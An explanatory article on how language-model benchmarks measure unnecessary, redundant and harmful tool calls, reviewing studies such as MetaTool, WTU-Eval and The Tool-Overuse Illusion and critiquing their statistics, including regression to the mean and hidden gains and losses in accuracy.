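# Scoring unnecessary and incorrect tool calls in language-model benchmarks

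## What is a tool call, and where can it go wrong?

A large language model needs other software to fetch a weather forecast, search the web or run a program, and it reaches that software through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, with a tool name and arguments, that the model writes and the software executes. The software and the prompts that present the tools to the model together make up the harness. To measure how well models use tools, researchers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the output.

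A tool call such as a search takes time and often money, and its result may be wrong or irrelevant. The survey *LLM With Tools* (Shen, 2024) lists lower efficiency, higher cost and errors as reasons to avoid a call when the model can do the task without one. A benchmark should therefore score both whether the model should have called a tool and whether it made the call well. A benchmark that reports only the share of correct final answers does not distinguish between the two.

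### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "What is 7 × 9?" into an assistant that has a calculator and a web search.

The harness puts a description of each tool into the prompt, alongside the question. A description usually includes the tool's name, a sentence on what it does, and a list of its parameters. The calculator might take one parameter, an arithmetic expression written as text.

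The model next decides whether to call a tool, answer directly, ask the user a question, or say that it cannot meet the request. Any current model can answer 7 × 9 without a tool. If it calls one anyway, it has to choose the tool (here, the calculator) and fill in the arguments ("7*9"), both in the format that the harness expects. The model only writes the call as structured text. The harness reads that text, runs the calculator and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads "63" and either makes another call or writes its final answer.

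For longer requests, the model repeats this loop several times. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user wants a birthday surprise for a friend whose favourite actress is Hailee Steinfeld. The model writes that it should find out more about her, calls a tool with her name as the argument, gets back her age and recent films, and suggests a Spider-Woman mask because she had just voiced that character.

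Shen writes the tool-use loop as a chain of functions. The user's instruction $u$ gives an intent, $i = f_{intent}(u)$. The intent and the set of tools $T$ give a plan, $p = f_{plan}(i, T)$. Executing the plan changes the state of the environment from $e$ to $e' = f_{exec}(p, e)$. The model then uses feedback from the new state to adjust the plan, and repeats this until the task is done. The scheme has no separate function for deciding whether to call a tool. A direct answer is presumably a plan with no tools, which makes the decision easy to overlook. *MetaTool Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) makes this decision the first of four stages, followed by choosing the tool, setting its parameters, and deciding what to do with the result.

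### The decision and what follows it

Leaving aside for a moment the options of asking and declining, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The model calls a tool | The model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| The question needs a tool | Justified call | Missed call |
| The question does not need a tool | Unnecessary call | Correct direct answer |

Calling the calculator for 7 × 9 belongs in the bottom left. Many models would get the product of two eight-digit numbers wrong unaided, and for those models an answer from memory would be a missed call. "Need" means that the particular model fails the question without a tool, so the same question can be in different rows for different models.

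A model can still make mistakes after rightly deciding to call a tool, and these are use errors. With the eight-digit numbers, the model might send the problem to the web search, drop a digit when copying the numbers into the calculator, or misread the correct product. Errors in practice are often more mundane. In *API-Bank*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a small model called Lynx to use APIs (application programming interfaces, through which one program sends requests to another) and then examined its failures. Lynx passed placeholders instead of real values, wrote dates in a format the tool could not read, left out parameters, and gave a company's name to a tool that required its stock code.

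In a table of final accuracy, a dropped digit and a missed tool call each appear as one wrong answer, though their fixes have little in common.

Published labels do not always separate errors of decision from errors of use. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, sorts "non-necessary" calls into four groups: calls that repeat evidence, calls aimed at the wrong goal, calls to the wrong tool, and calls whose evidence the model never used. At least the last two can follow a sound decision to call a tool. A rate of unnecessary calls from that paper is therefore not comparable to a rate from a paper that counts only bad decisions.

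### Three kinds of unnecessary call

A tool call is redundant if the model could have answered correctly without it, such as a calculator call for 7 × 9. *Redundant Checks Before Action* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model, before taking an action, may make an optional check that can only repeat a fact it already has.

Definitions of a necessary call also vary. *AdaVDR* (2026), a paper on research with video, counts a call as necessary if it retrieves useful information that the model cannot recover when the researchers bypass the call. It counts every other call as redundant, even a search that the model had good reason to make but that found nothing.

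An irrelevant call is one the model makes when none of the offered tools fits the request. For example, a user asks for a Welsh translation of a sentence, the only tool is a weather lookup, and the model looks up the weather in Cardiff. Under the rule in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), the correct response is to explain that the tool does not fit or simply to reply in text.

The remaining kind is the call made with missing information. A user writes "Book me a table for Friday", the booking tool requires a restaurant and a number of guests, and the model makes them up when it should have asked. This can look exactly like a use error, since both put a bad value in the arguments, and they can be distinguished only by reading the conversation. For example, a model that fails to turn the company name a user gave into a stock code has made the right call with a wrong argument, but if the user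 never named a company, any call was premature.

Separately, a call is harmful if it makes the answer worse than the same model's answer without the tool. Calling a calculator for 7 × 9 takes extra time but leaves the answer at 63. A web search for the capital of Australia could do harm if a model that knew the answer was "Canberra" read a page about common quiz mistakes and answered "Sydney" instead. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, a call can do harm only on a question the model would have got right by itself, because a wrong answer can't score any lower. The results in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) are consistent with this. Across all the models compared, tools helped most where the model needed them. Elsewhere they often changed nothing and sometimes introduced errors.

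### Three runs and two trivial policies

To judge whether a tool call is redundant or harmful, an evaluator has to know what the model would have done without the tool. The cleanest way to find out is to run the same model on the same questions under different conditions. In a no-tool run, the model has no access to tools, and it needs a tool for the questions it fails. In a forced-tool run, the model must call the tool. The tool's utility on each question is the score with the tool minus the no-tool score. In a free-choice run, the model decides whether to call the tool, so only this run tests that decision.

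For 7 × 9, the model answers 63 in both the no-tool run and the forced-tool run. The model didn't need the tool, so the tool's utility is zero and a call in the free-choice run would be redundant.

Not every study uses all three. *$R^2$* (2026), which concerns tools for examining images, compares repeated runs with tools enabled and disabled and labels each question tool-independent, tool-beneficial or tool-harmful. Models can use tools in the enabled condition but don't have to, so the method also has to check whether they made any calls. The paper sensibly warns that a question's label does not show whether each call helped. For example, a model may request four close-ups of an image while answering one question, and only one of them may help.

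A model's score for deciding whether to call a tool should be compared with two baselines that use no judgment, one that always calls a tool and one that never does. Their call rates, meaning the share of questions with at least one tool call, are 100% and 0%. A model that cannot beat both has not shown that it can tell questions that need a tool from those that don't.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests four small open models on 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. Each model first answered every question ten times without tools, and a question counted as needing a tool if the model failed even once. The model was then offered a calculator or a search tool and chose whether to use it. The table shows how often that choice disagreed with the need, and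 how often the two trivial policies would have disagreed, calculated from the same counts.

| Model and questions | Model's own choices | Never call | Always call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 42% | 14% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 27% | 21% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 54% | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 31% | 26% | 74% |
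| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 42% | 31% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 31% | 28% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 33% | 27% | 73% |

In seven of eight cases, never calling a tool would have produced fewer mismatches than the model did. The strict rule of one failure in ten counts more questions as needing a tool, which puts the never-call policy at a disadvantage.

The mismatch rate does not show that these models should stop using tools, because it counts a missed call and a redundant call as equally bad. With a calculator, a missed call is worse, since it risks a wrong answer while a redundant call only takes a moment. The rate also hides differences in how well models recognize when they need the calculator. Qwen3-8B called it on 76% of the arithmetic problems that needed it and 45% of those that did not, so it over-called but still called more often when it needed to. Llama-3.2-3B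 called it on 25% of the problems that needed it and 31% of those that did not, which is slightly worse than chance. Two separate rates are more informative than one combined figure, at least for a model that heavily over-calls or under-calls.

### The early benchmarks

The idea of handing parts of a problem to other software is older than today's chatbots. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces it through systems such as MRKL, where the language model routes subproblems to specialised modules, and TALM, which trained smaller models to write tool calls and use the results. ReAct introduced the now common cycle of thought, action and observation in 2022. A year later, Toolformer had a model teach itself when and how to call tools.

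The first large benchmarks mostly did not test whether a model knew when to call a tool. Li and colleagues built API-Bank with 73 working tools and 314 dialogues containing 753 calls. For the basic calling task, annotators received a few tools and imagined a query that those tools could resolve. The benchmark's list of error types has no entry for unnecessary calls, though it does include "No API Call", which made up 37% of the errors by Alpaca-7B, a small open model.

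Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) worked the same way on a larger scale in *Gorilla*. GPT-4 wrote ten requests for each of 1,645 APIs. The expected output was always a call, and the researchers checked the model's call by comparing its structure with a reference. They did distinguish calls to invented APIs from wrong calls to real ones. For *ToolLLM*, Qin and colleagues had ChatGPT write instructions around APIs sampled from a set of 16,464. They measured how often a model completed an instruction within a budget and which of two solutions was better. A model could finish by giving up, but the instructions were written to be carried out with tools.

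On test sets like these, a model that always calls a tool almost always makes the right decision about whether to call one, so a high score isn't evidence that a model avoids unnecessary calls. Designing the tests this way made sense at the time, because there were plenty of errors to measure in the calls themselves. Without documentation to consult, GPT-4 scored between 18% and 39% on Gorilla's three collections of APIs.

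Huang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that existing benchmarks mainly covered the parameters and the handling of results, although their own comparison lists API-Bank as also covering the decision whether to call a tool. For MetaTool, they collected 515 queries that need a tool and 515 that do not. The model saw a query and some general reasons for using tools, and had to say whether it needed one. For the harder borderline requests, such as complex calculations and long summaries, they kept only queries that all their test models could solve or that none could. This makes the labels clear, but it also removes the cases in which the right decision depends on the model.

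ChatGPT was the most accurate of the eight models, at 75% with no worked examples in the prompt. The other seven ranged from 52% to 65%, on a test where always answering yes gives 50%. The paper also reports F1, which combines precision (how many of the yeses were right) with recall (how many of the tool-needing queries got a yes). Always answering yes gives an F1 of 67. Two models that were not much better than chance at identifying which queries needed a tool got very different F1 scores. Llama2-7b, given five examples, answered yes to 99% of the queries that needed a tool and scored 67, while Llama2-13b, given none, answered yes to 6% of them and scored 12.

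The same effect undermines part of the paper's interpretation, that higher F1 after five examples is a general improvement. The examples mostly taught Vicuna-13b to answer yes, which raised its F1 from 42 to 68 but lowered its accuracy from 61% to 55%.

Another MetaTool task removes the right tool, and others like it, from the list, so the only correct choice is "none". ChatGPT chose correctly half the time, the other seven models less than 7% of the time, and human respondents 96% of the time. These models are long out of date, so their scores are no guide to current ones, but the task's design is less dated.

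Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, objected that MetaTool's yes-or-no queries come with no tools attached and stop after a single turn. They wrote a larger test with multi-turn conversations and cases in which the tools are unnecessary, available or missing, but their main measure was still whether the model made the right decision. MetaTool's yes-or-no test ran no tools and scored no answers, so a mistaken yes counted the same whether the call would have wasted half a second or replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Distinguishing these errors requires running the tools and scoring the results, as WTU-Eval and later benchmarks do.

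## How can a good accuracy score hide harmful tool use?

Running the same model with and without tools gives two accuracy scores, and the difference between them measures only the net effect of the tools. Accuracy can rise even if using tools makes many correct answers wrong, as long as it corrects slightly more wrong ones.

### Repaired minus broken

Each question falls into one of four groups. The model may get it right in both runs, wrong in both, right only with tools (a repaired answer), or right only without them (a broken answer). Accuracy without tools counts the questions that are right in both runs plus the broken ones. Accuracy with tools counts those right in both runs plus the repaired ones. When one is subtracted from the other, the questions right in both runs cancel:

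$$A_{\text{tools}} - A_{\text{no tools}} = \frac{\text{repaired} - \text{broken}}{\text{all questions}}$$

Suppose two systems each get 70 of 100 questions right without tools.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right without tools | 70 | 70 |
| Repaired | 15 | 3 |
| Broken | 12 | 0 |
| Right with tools | 73 | 73 |

With tools, System A gets 12 questions wrong that it could already answer, which is a lot of new errors for a net gain of three. It also has more room to improve than System B. If each system kept the better of its two answers to every question, with and without tools, System A would score 85 and System B would stay at 73. System A's developers should work on when the model calls its tools and how much it relies on their results, while System B's developers need to make tool use correct more of the model's wrong answers.

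Real systems can resemble System A. *ReVision* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on 11,572 questions about images, with and without web search and a Python interpreter. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 60.1% with the tools, but 9.7% of the questions went from right to wrong, about one in six of those the model had answered correctly without them. By the identity above, about 12% must have gone from wrong to right. On WorldVQA, one of the six benchmarks in the set, accuracy was 36.3% in both conditions, even though about 220 of the 3,000 answers went from right to wrong and about 220 from wrong to right.

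A model can abandon a correct answer even when the tool returns a correct result. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, describe a multiple-choice question on the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. One option gave only the number, 98,770. The correct option gave both the number and an equivalent formula. Without tools, the model put 99% of its probability on the correct option. After using Python to confirm that the number and the formula were equal, it switched to the number alone, on the grounds that a single value was more direct.

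Some changes are due to chance, because a model that samples its answers will change some of them between two identical runs. If it has an 80% chance of getting each question right, 16% of its answers will go from right to wrong between two no-tool runs, and another 16% will go from wrong to right. On average, chance adds equally to the repaired and broken answers, so it inflates both counts without biasing the net change. Pan and colleagues' reversal rates compare runs with tools against runs without, so some unknown part of the 9.7% is due to chance, which a second no-tool run would help measure.

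Gains and losses can also cancel out when the tools stay the same but the conversation changes. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) offered Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool it did not need for 500 questions, once in a fresh conversation and once after an earlier tool call. Its accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, from 65.6% to 63.2%, because 74 answers went from wrong to right while 86 went from right to wrong. They asked each question once per condition, so these counts include changes due to chance.

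Tool use can also improve results on one kind of question and worsen them on another. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions. Half were unanswerable, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. On these, a model gets credit for declining to give a definite answer. With search, average accuracy on the answerable half rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention on the other half fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. (The paper's text gives these as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%.) The net gain over the whole set was about 3 points. Many benchmarks contain only answerable questions, and would have shown a gain of 13 points and no loss.

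### Separating calls from the mere presence of a tool

The identity does not show whether the model called anything. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, split each side in two:

$$A_{\text{tools}} - A_{\text{no tools}} = \text{call gain} + \text{no-call gain} - \text{call harm} - \text{no-call harm}$$

Call gain is the share of all questions that the model gets wrong without tools but right after calling one. No-call gain is the share it gets wrong without tools but right when a tool is available and it doesn't call it. Call harm and no-call harm are the corresponding shares that it gets right without tools but wrong when a tool is available.

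They used this to track two vision models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Both models could crop and enlarge parts of an image. Late in training, the tool's gains and harms both shrank, but the gap between accuracy with and without the tool stayed roughly constant and hid these changes. The harms shrank because Qwen3-VL made fewer harmful calls, while Qwen2.5-VL mostly lost fewer answers on questions where it made no call. The gains shrank because both models were getting better without the tool, which left fewer errors for it to fix. By the paper's measure, more than 70% of the total change during training appeared in the no-tool runs. Anyone who looked only at the rising score with tools would have credited the tool with improvement that came mostly from the model itself.

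### Costs and reasoning that accuracy leaves out

The four groups don't capture some problems. A redundant call that leaves a right answer right counts as neither a repair nor a breakage, however many resources it uses. The same is true of ten searches that leave a wrong answer wrong.

Xie and colleagues measured this overhead as a weighted total per correct response. They added the tokens (word fragments) the model wrote, a quarter of the tokens it read, and 500 for every search, then divided by the number of correct responses. When they raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high, overall accuracy went from 60.4% to 60.0%, while the total per correct response rose from 517 to 1,492. Some of that increase came from longer reasoning rather than wasted searches. In another test, they varied the number of searches directly by raising a limit from 0 to 19. o4-mini's accuracy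 on answerable questions peaked at around seven searches and then levelled off, but the total per correct response kept rising.

A model can also use worse reasoning to reach a right answer when it has a tool. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition mathematics problems, with and without a Python interpreter. The researchers chose problems that code helps with but is not enough to solve. For example, a model asked for the minimum of an expression might use Python to try many values and report the smallest, whereas without Python it would derive the answer, and it gets the same credit for a correct answer either way.

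The researchers compared the reasoning only on problems with a correct final answer. They measured what share of a reference solution's steps the model left out, and had GPT-5 judge which of the model's two solutions had fewer errors. A separate model trained to check mathematical steps gave a third score.

| Model | Final accuracy, no tools → tools | Reference steps missing, no tools → tools | Judge prefers the solution with tools |
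|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% → 28.7% | 45.7% → 49.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% → 27.0% | 48.1% → 49.9% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 45.5% → 47.6% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 38.8% → 43.8% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% → 25.1% | 54.2% → 56.6% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% → 45.7% | 40.2% → 40.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 50.9% → 52.8% | 58.6% |

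All seven models left out more of the reference steps when they had Python, and the step checker's score fell for six of them. But the judge preferred the solutions written with tools for two of the seven, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, which also gained by far the most accuracy. The paper's summary, that reasoning gets worse as accuracy rises, fits the other five models better, but their accuracy rose little or not at all.

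The measures also have problems. A valid solution that takes a different route from the reference loses marks for missing steps. The step checker gave its lowest scores to GPT-5, which solved the most problems. If the extra problems that a model solves with Python are harder, its average reasoning score can fall even though it reasons no worse on the rest. The researchers also read 70 solutions and found code replacing reasoning in 54% of them, but they had picked the most suspicious cases, so that figure is a poor estimate of how common this is.

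There is moderate evidence that access to code makes written solutions less complete, and weaker evidence that it makes them worse. A numerical search is often fine for someone who needs only the number, but it is little help to a student who wants a proof.

### The GSM8K experiment

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* makes the most direct attempt to show that tool use does harm on easy questions. It tests 16 models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, with a Python interpreter as the tool. Each model first answered every problem eight times without the tool. Problems it got right at least half the time went into its "simple" set, and the rest went into its "complex" set. The model then answered each problem eight more times with the option to use Python.

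| Models | Simple, no tools → tools | Complex, no tools → tools | Calls per question, simple / complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models | 93.2% → 86.4% | 16.4% → 46.0% | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Four models trained to use tools | 93.2% → 89.9% | 18.3% → 29.1% | 1.42 / 1.57 |
| Six general open models | 95.8% → 81.3% | 14.1% → 15.6% | 0.86 / 0.93 |

In every group, accuracy fell on simple questions and rose on complex ones. The models made nearly as many tool calls when they didn't need help as when they did. The paper partly attributes this to training that rewards only the final answer.

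The averages hide a lot of variation. Two Llama models account for most of the fall among the open models. Llama 3.1 lost 28 points on simple questions and Llama 3.2 lost 49, and both also lost accuracy on complex ones. The four Qwen models in that group lost only 2.5 points on average. For some models, call frequency also differs more between simple and complex questions than it does on average. Qwen3-8B, for instance, made 0.56 calls per simple question and 0.92 per complex one.

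Two models improved on simple questions. SimpleTIR-7B, whose training filtered out examples with wasted turns, rose from 89.9% to 96.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 71.0% to 72.8%, but its result is hard to trust. Only 360 of the 1,319 problems counted as simple for it, which puts its overall accuracy without tools at about 36%. Llama 3.2, with only three billion parameters, scored about 77% on the same problems. Haiku's low score looks more like a fault in the no-tool run, such as answers in the wrong format, than weak arithmetic.

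### Does regression to the mean explain it?

The procedure uses the same eight no-tool answers to sort each question and set its baseline, with no fresh set described for the baseline. This creates a statistical problem because luck in those answers affects both the sorting and the baseline.

Suppose a model answers 256 questions eight times each, with a 50% chance of being right each time, and a tool has no effect on its accuracy. By chance, it will get about 163 of the questions right at least four times. These are classed as simple and have an average score of 61%. The other 93 are classed as complex and average 31%. When the model answers again with the tool, both groups average about 50%. The tool therefore seems to lower accuracy by 11 points on simple questions and raise it by 19 on complex ones. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes a similar pattern in question-by-question comparisons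 of Llama and Qwen models, where accuracy mostly rose on questions with low baseline accuracy and mostly fell on those with high baseline accuracy.

Regression to the mean must cause some of the reported changes, but the falls on simple questions are too large for it to explain them fully. It shifts correct answers between the two sets but, on average, leaves the total unchanged. GPT-5.2's score fell by 4.3 points on its 1,260 simple questions, and it scored 11% without tools on its 59 complex ones. For regression alone to cause that fall, its score on the complex questions would have to rise by 91 points, to more than 100%.

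The paper gives the sizes of the two sets for 15 of the models. Weighting the results by these sizes shows that 13 of the 15 also did worse overall with Python, and these overall scores don't depend on the sorting.

| Model | Overall accuracy, no tools → tools |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.3% → 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% → 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.3% → 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.5% → 76.0% |
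| GLM-4.6 | 89.2% → 87.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro lost only 2 points overall because a 7.6-point gain from complex questions offset most of a 9.8-point loss from simple ones. Regression inflates both the 7.6 and 9.8 figures.

The gains on complex questions are less certain because the complex sets are small, so chance affects their scores more. GPT-5.2's rise from 11% to 17% on 59 questions could easily be regression to the mean, but Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 12% to 63% is far too large for that.

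A later experiment in the same paper mostly avoids the problem. It sorts questions by how often a model answered them correctly in 1,024 attempts without tools, so luck has very little effect on the sorting, and then compares those results with eight separate attempts with tools. Gemini 3, Qwen3-8B and ReTool-32B (one of the models trained to use tools) still gained most on questions they usually failed and lost accuracy on those they nearly always got right. For Qwen3-8B, tools began to lower accuracy once its no-tool accuracy reached about 80%. Tools can't improve accuracy on questions a model always gets right, so the size of the drop is what matters there. For Qwen2.5-7B and the two Llama models, tools lowered accuracy at every level of no-tool accuracy.

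Zhao and colleagues also tried to rule out regression to the mean, with less success. They took 11,521 cases in which Qwen3-Coder-30B put at least 80% of its probability on the right answer before using a tool. In 16.3% of these, the probability ended below 50%. They then kept the starting values and shuffled the observed changes at random among the questions. After shuffling, the share ending below 50% was 5.5%, or 10.3% when they shuffled only within the same benchmark and difficulty level. The excess could be harm from tools, but it could also be regression. A starting value that is high by luck tends to be followed by a fall, and shuffling breaks that link, so the shuffled figures leave out much of the regression they were meant to account for. A second no-tool run would be a better control here too.

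### Losses without calls

The fall in accuracy is real, but calls did not cause all of it. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* repeats its test on 60 problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition. On the problems that DeepSeek-R1 usually solved unaided, its accuracy fell by 24 points when Python was available, though it made only 0.13 calls per question. Even if every call had spoiled a different answer, calls would explain only 13 of those points. GLM-4.6 lost 16 points with 0.07 calls per question, so calls could explain at most 7. These sets contain just 13 and 15 problems, and regression to the mean probably accounts for some of the drop that calls cannot explain.

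Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, found a similar loss on GSM8K without sorting the questions at all. GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 75.4% with a calculator. They then added distracting text to the problems and changed one part of the set-up at a time:

| Condition | GPT-4.1-mini, problems with distracting text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 90.7% |
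| Prompt in tool-calling format, no tool | 86.8% |
| Calls allowed, but they return only a placeholder | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 76.6% |

The overall loss of 14 points therefore consists of a 4-point loss from the prompt format, a 38-point loss from calling a tool that returns nothing useful, and a 28-point gain once the calculator works. The 38-point figure probably overstates the harm of calling a tool, because a model that calls the calculator and gets a placeholder is worse off than one that never called it. The 28-point gain then includes undoing that damage. The 4-point loss is easier to interpret, since that condition has no tool to call.

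Shorter reasoning is one possible cause of such losses. Pan and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B wrote 60% to 90% less reasoning per turn when tools were available, though they do not claim that this caused its wrong answers.

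## What happens when a model is offered tools it does not need?

*WTU-EVAL* (Ning, Su and colleagues, 2024), short for "whether-or-not tool usage evaluation", is an early benchmark that compares runs with and without tools, including on questions that should not need them.

### The four regions of WTU-Eval

WTU-Eval has four tools (a translator, a calculator, a web search and a Wikipedia search) and eleven datasets. Six of the datasets require a tool. MLQA pairs English passages with questions in Arabic, ASDiv, GSM8K and MathQA contain maths problems, HotpotQA requires facts from Wikipedia, and RealtimeQA covers current news. The other five, the "general" datasets, should need no tool. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, RACE tests reading comprehension, and RTE tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. In PIQA, the model chooses which of two methods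 would achieve an everyday goal, and in HellaSwag it chooses the most sensible continuation of a text.

Ning and colleagues tested eight models: ChatGPT (the June 2023 version), OpenAI's older Text-Davinci-003, ChatGLM3-6B, Zephyr-7B, and four versions of Llama 2. The Llama versions were a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a chat model, each in two sizes. The combinations of question type and access to tools form four regions.

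| | No tools | Tools on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Six tool datasets | R1 | R2 |
| Five general datasets | R3 | R4 |

R1 and R3 are no-tool runs, and R2 and R4 are free-choice runs. The change from R1 to R2 measures how much a model gains from tools where they ought to help. A small gain could mean that the model rarely called tools or called them badly. The change from R3 to R4 measures how much the model loses when it could have ignored the tools.

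The benchmark also records a call rate, counting only the first call on each question.

In R4, any tool call makes the answer wrong by rule. In one example, a passage says that people buy takeaway meals outside, and the question asks where they often eat them. ChatGPT correctly noted that the passage, as printed, did not give the answer, and searched the web. The harness stopped it with an error message that tools were not allowed on general data. ChatGPT might well have answered "at home" if it had been allowed to continue.

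Under this rule, R4 accuracy can never exceed 100% minus the call rate, so the scoring itself causes part of the drop from R3 to R4. WTU-Eval also cannot distinguish redundant calls from harmful ones on the general datasets, because it never scores the answer that would have followed the call.

### The results

ChatGPT's scores on the general datasets fell steeply when it had tools and no worked examples in the prompt. They partly recovered when the prompt included one example of using a tool and one of answering directly. The last column shows scores from a separate test without tools, where the prompt included an example and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

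| ChatGPT | No tools (R3) | Tools, no examples (R4) | Tools, with examples (R4) | No tools, reasoning and an example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89% | 6% | 76.25% | 81% |
| RACE | 79.09% | 30% | 77.46% | 83.47% |
| PIQA | 84% | 39% | 58.75% | 86% |
| RTE | 78% | 12% | 50% | 78% |
| HellaSwag | 75% | 28% | 50% | 66% |

The 83-point fall on BoolQ is the largest in the benchmark. The paper's text attributes this fall to Text-Davinci-003, but its table lists it under ChatGPT. Text-Davinci-003's score fell by 59 points, from 79% to 20%.

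The last column is the fairer baseline for the runs with examples, because those prompts also asked for reasoning. Against it, ChatGPT lost about 5 points on BoolQ rather than 13. It still lost about 16 points on average over the five datasets, even though it could have ignored the tools.

The examples account for only part of the recovery. The prompts without examples listed all four tools, but the prompts with examples had room for only one, so Ning and colleagues averaged the scores from four separate prompts. On BoolQ, the number of tools hardly matters for ChatGPT, which still scored only 5% to 11% with one tool and no examples. Text-Davinci-003 scored 20% with all four tools, an average of 44% with one tool, and 58.5% with one tool and examples, so more than half of its recovery came from having fewer tools.

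Scores also depended on which tool was offered. With examples, Text-Davinci-003 scored 83% on BoolQ when offered a calculator and 38% when offered Wikipedia search. The paper concludes that the two search tools do more damage than the calculator and translator, but Zephyr-7B shows the reverse on the same dataset, scoring 8% when offered the calculator and 77% when offered Wikipedia search. Each of the five general test sets has only 100 questions, so a difference of about ten points between two scores could be chance, but these gaps are far larger.

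Text-Davinci-003 gained the most on the six tool datasets. Its unweighted average rose from 37% without tools to 48% with them, and to 52% with examples. ChatGPT's average rose only from 49% to 51% and then 53%. On GSM8K, ChatGPT's score fell from 67% to 58% with tools, and to 53% with examples. The paper describes both models as improving, with gains of up to 25 points on GSM8K, but only Text-Davinci-003 improved on that dataset.

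ChatGPT had less to gain from tools partly because it could answer many of the "tool" questions without one, including 79% of the ASDiv problems. The benchmark labels whole datasets as needing a tool or not, whereas newer benchmarks label need in other ways.

### How much of the damage comes from calls?

R4 tests more than whether a model avoids unnecessary tool calls. The prompt is much longer than in R3, and the model must write its answer in the ReAct format, as a labelled thought followed by an action and an input for that action. To answer directly, it must choose an action called "Finish" and put the answer in the input field. A model that can answer the question may still score zero if it gets the format wrong.

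The paper gives call rates only for Llama2-7B, in the runs with examples. On HellaSwag, those rates show that tool calls caused very little of the drop in score.

| Tool on offer | Call rate | Accuracy on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 0% | 19% |
| Calculator | 0% | 21% |
| Web search | 6% | 21% |
| Wikipedia search | 14% | 19% |
| Average | 5% | 20% |

Without tools, the base version of Llama2-7B scored 54% and the chat version 44%. The scores in the table match the base version, so the fall was 34 points (24 if measured from the chat version's score). With a call rate of 5%, calls can explain at most 5 points of the fall, and the rest must come from the longer prompt and the required format. In the first two rows, the model never called the translator or the calculator but still scored only about 20%.

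The test without tools supports this reading. When Ning and colleagues asked the base model to reason step by step and gave it an example, its HellaSwag score fell from 54% to 24%, within a few points of its score with tools. HellaSwag has four options per question, so random guessing would give 25%, and scores of 19% to 21% suggest that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

PIQA has a clearer case. When offered web search, the same model called it on 53% of the questions and answered none of the questions correctly. It therefore also failed the 47% on which it did not search. Guessing gets about half of PIQA right, so wrong choices alone could not produce that score.

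The runs without examples support the same conclusion. The base version of Llama2-13B scored 0% on all five general datasets, but it also scored 0% on four of the six tool datasets and under 10% on the other two. If its only problem were calling tools too eagerly, it should have done better on the tool datasets.

The paper gives no call rate for ChatGPT on BoolQ, so readers cannot split its 83-point fall in the same way. ChatGPT scored only 11% when its sole tool was an Arabic-to-English translator, which doesn't help with an English question about an English passage. It may have called the translator anyway, but trouble with the format seems at least as likely to explain the low score.

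### The missing control

The same prompt with the tools disabled would separate the two causes. The evaluator would keep the instructions, tool descriptions and ReAct format, and add a line saying that every tool is offline and that "Finish" is the only permitted action. With the accuracy in each condition written as $A$, the total loss then splits into two parts:

$$A_{R3} - A_{R4} = (A_{R3} - A_{\text{disabled}}) + (A_{\text{disabled}} - A_{R4})$$

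The first part is the loss caused by the prompt and format. The second is the loss caused by the model being able to call a tool, including WTU-Eval's penalty for calling one. Another run without the tool descriptions would show whether the descriptions or the format did more harm.

Evaluators still often fail to separate the effect of describing tools in the prompt from the effect of giving the model access to them. *PRIOR* (November 2026), a paper on training models to use image tools and code, removes the tool descriptions for its no-tool run. This is a sensible way to measure the total effect of tool access, but it changes both the prompt and the access at once.

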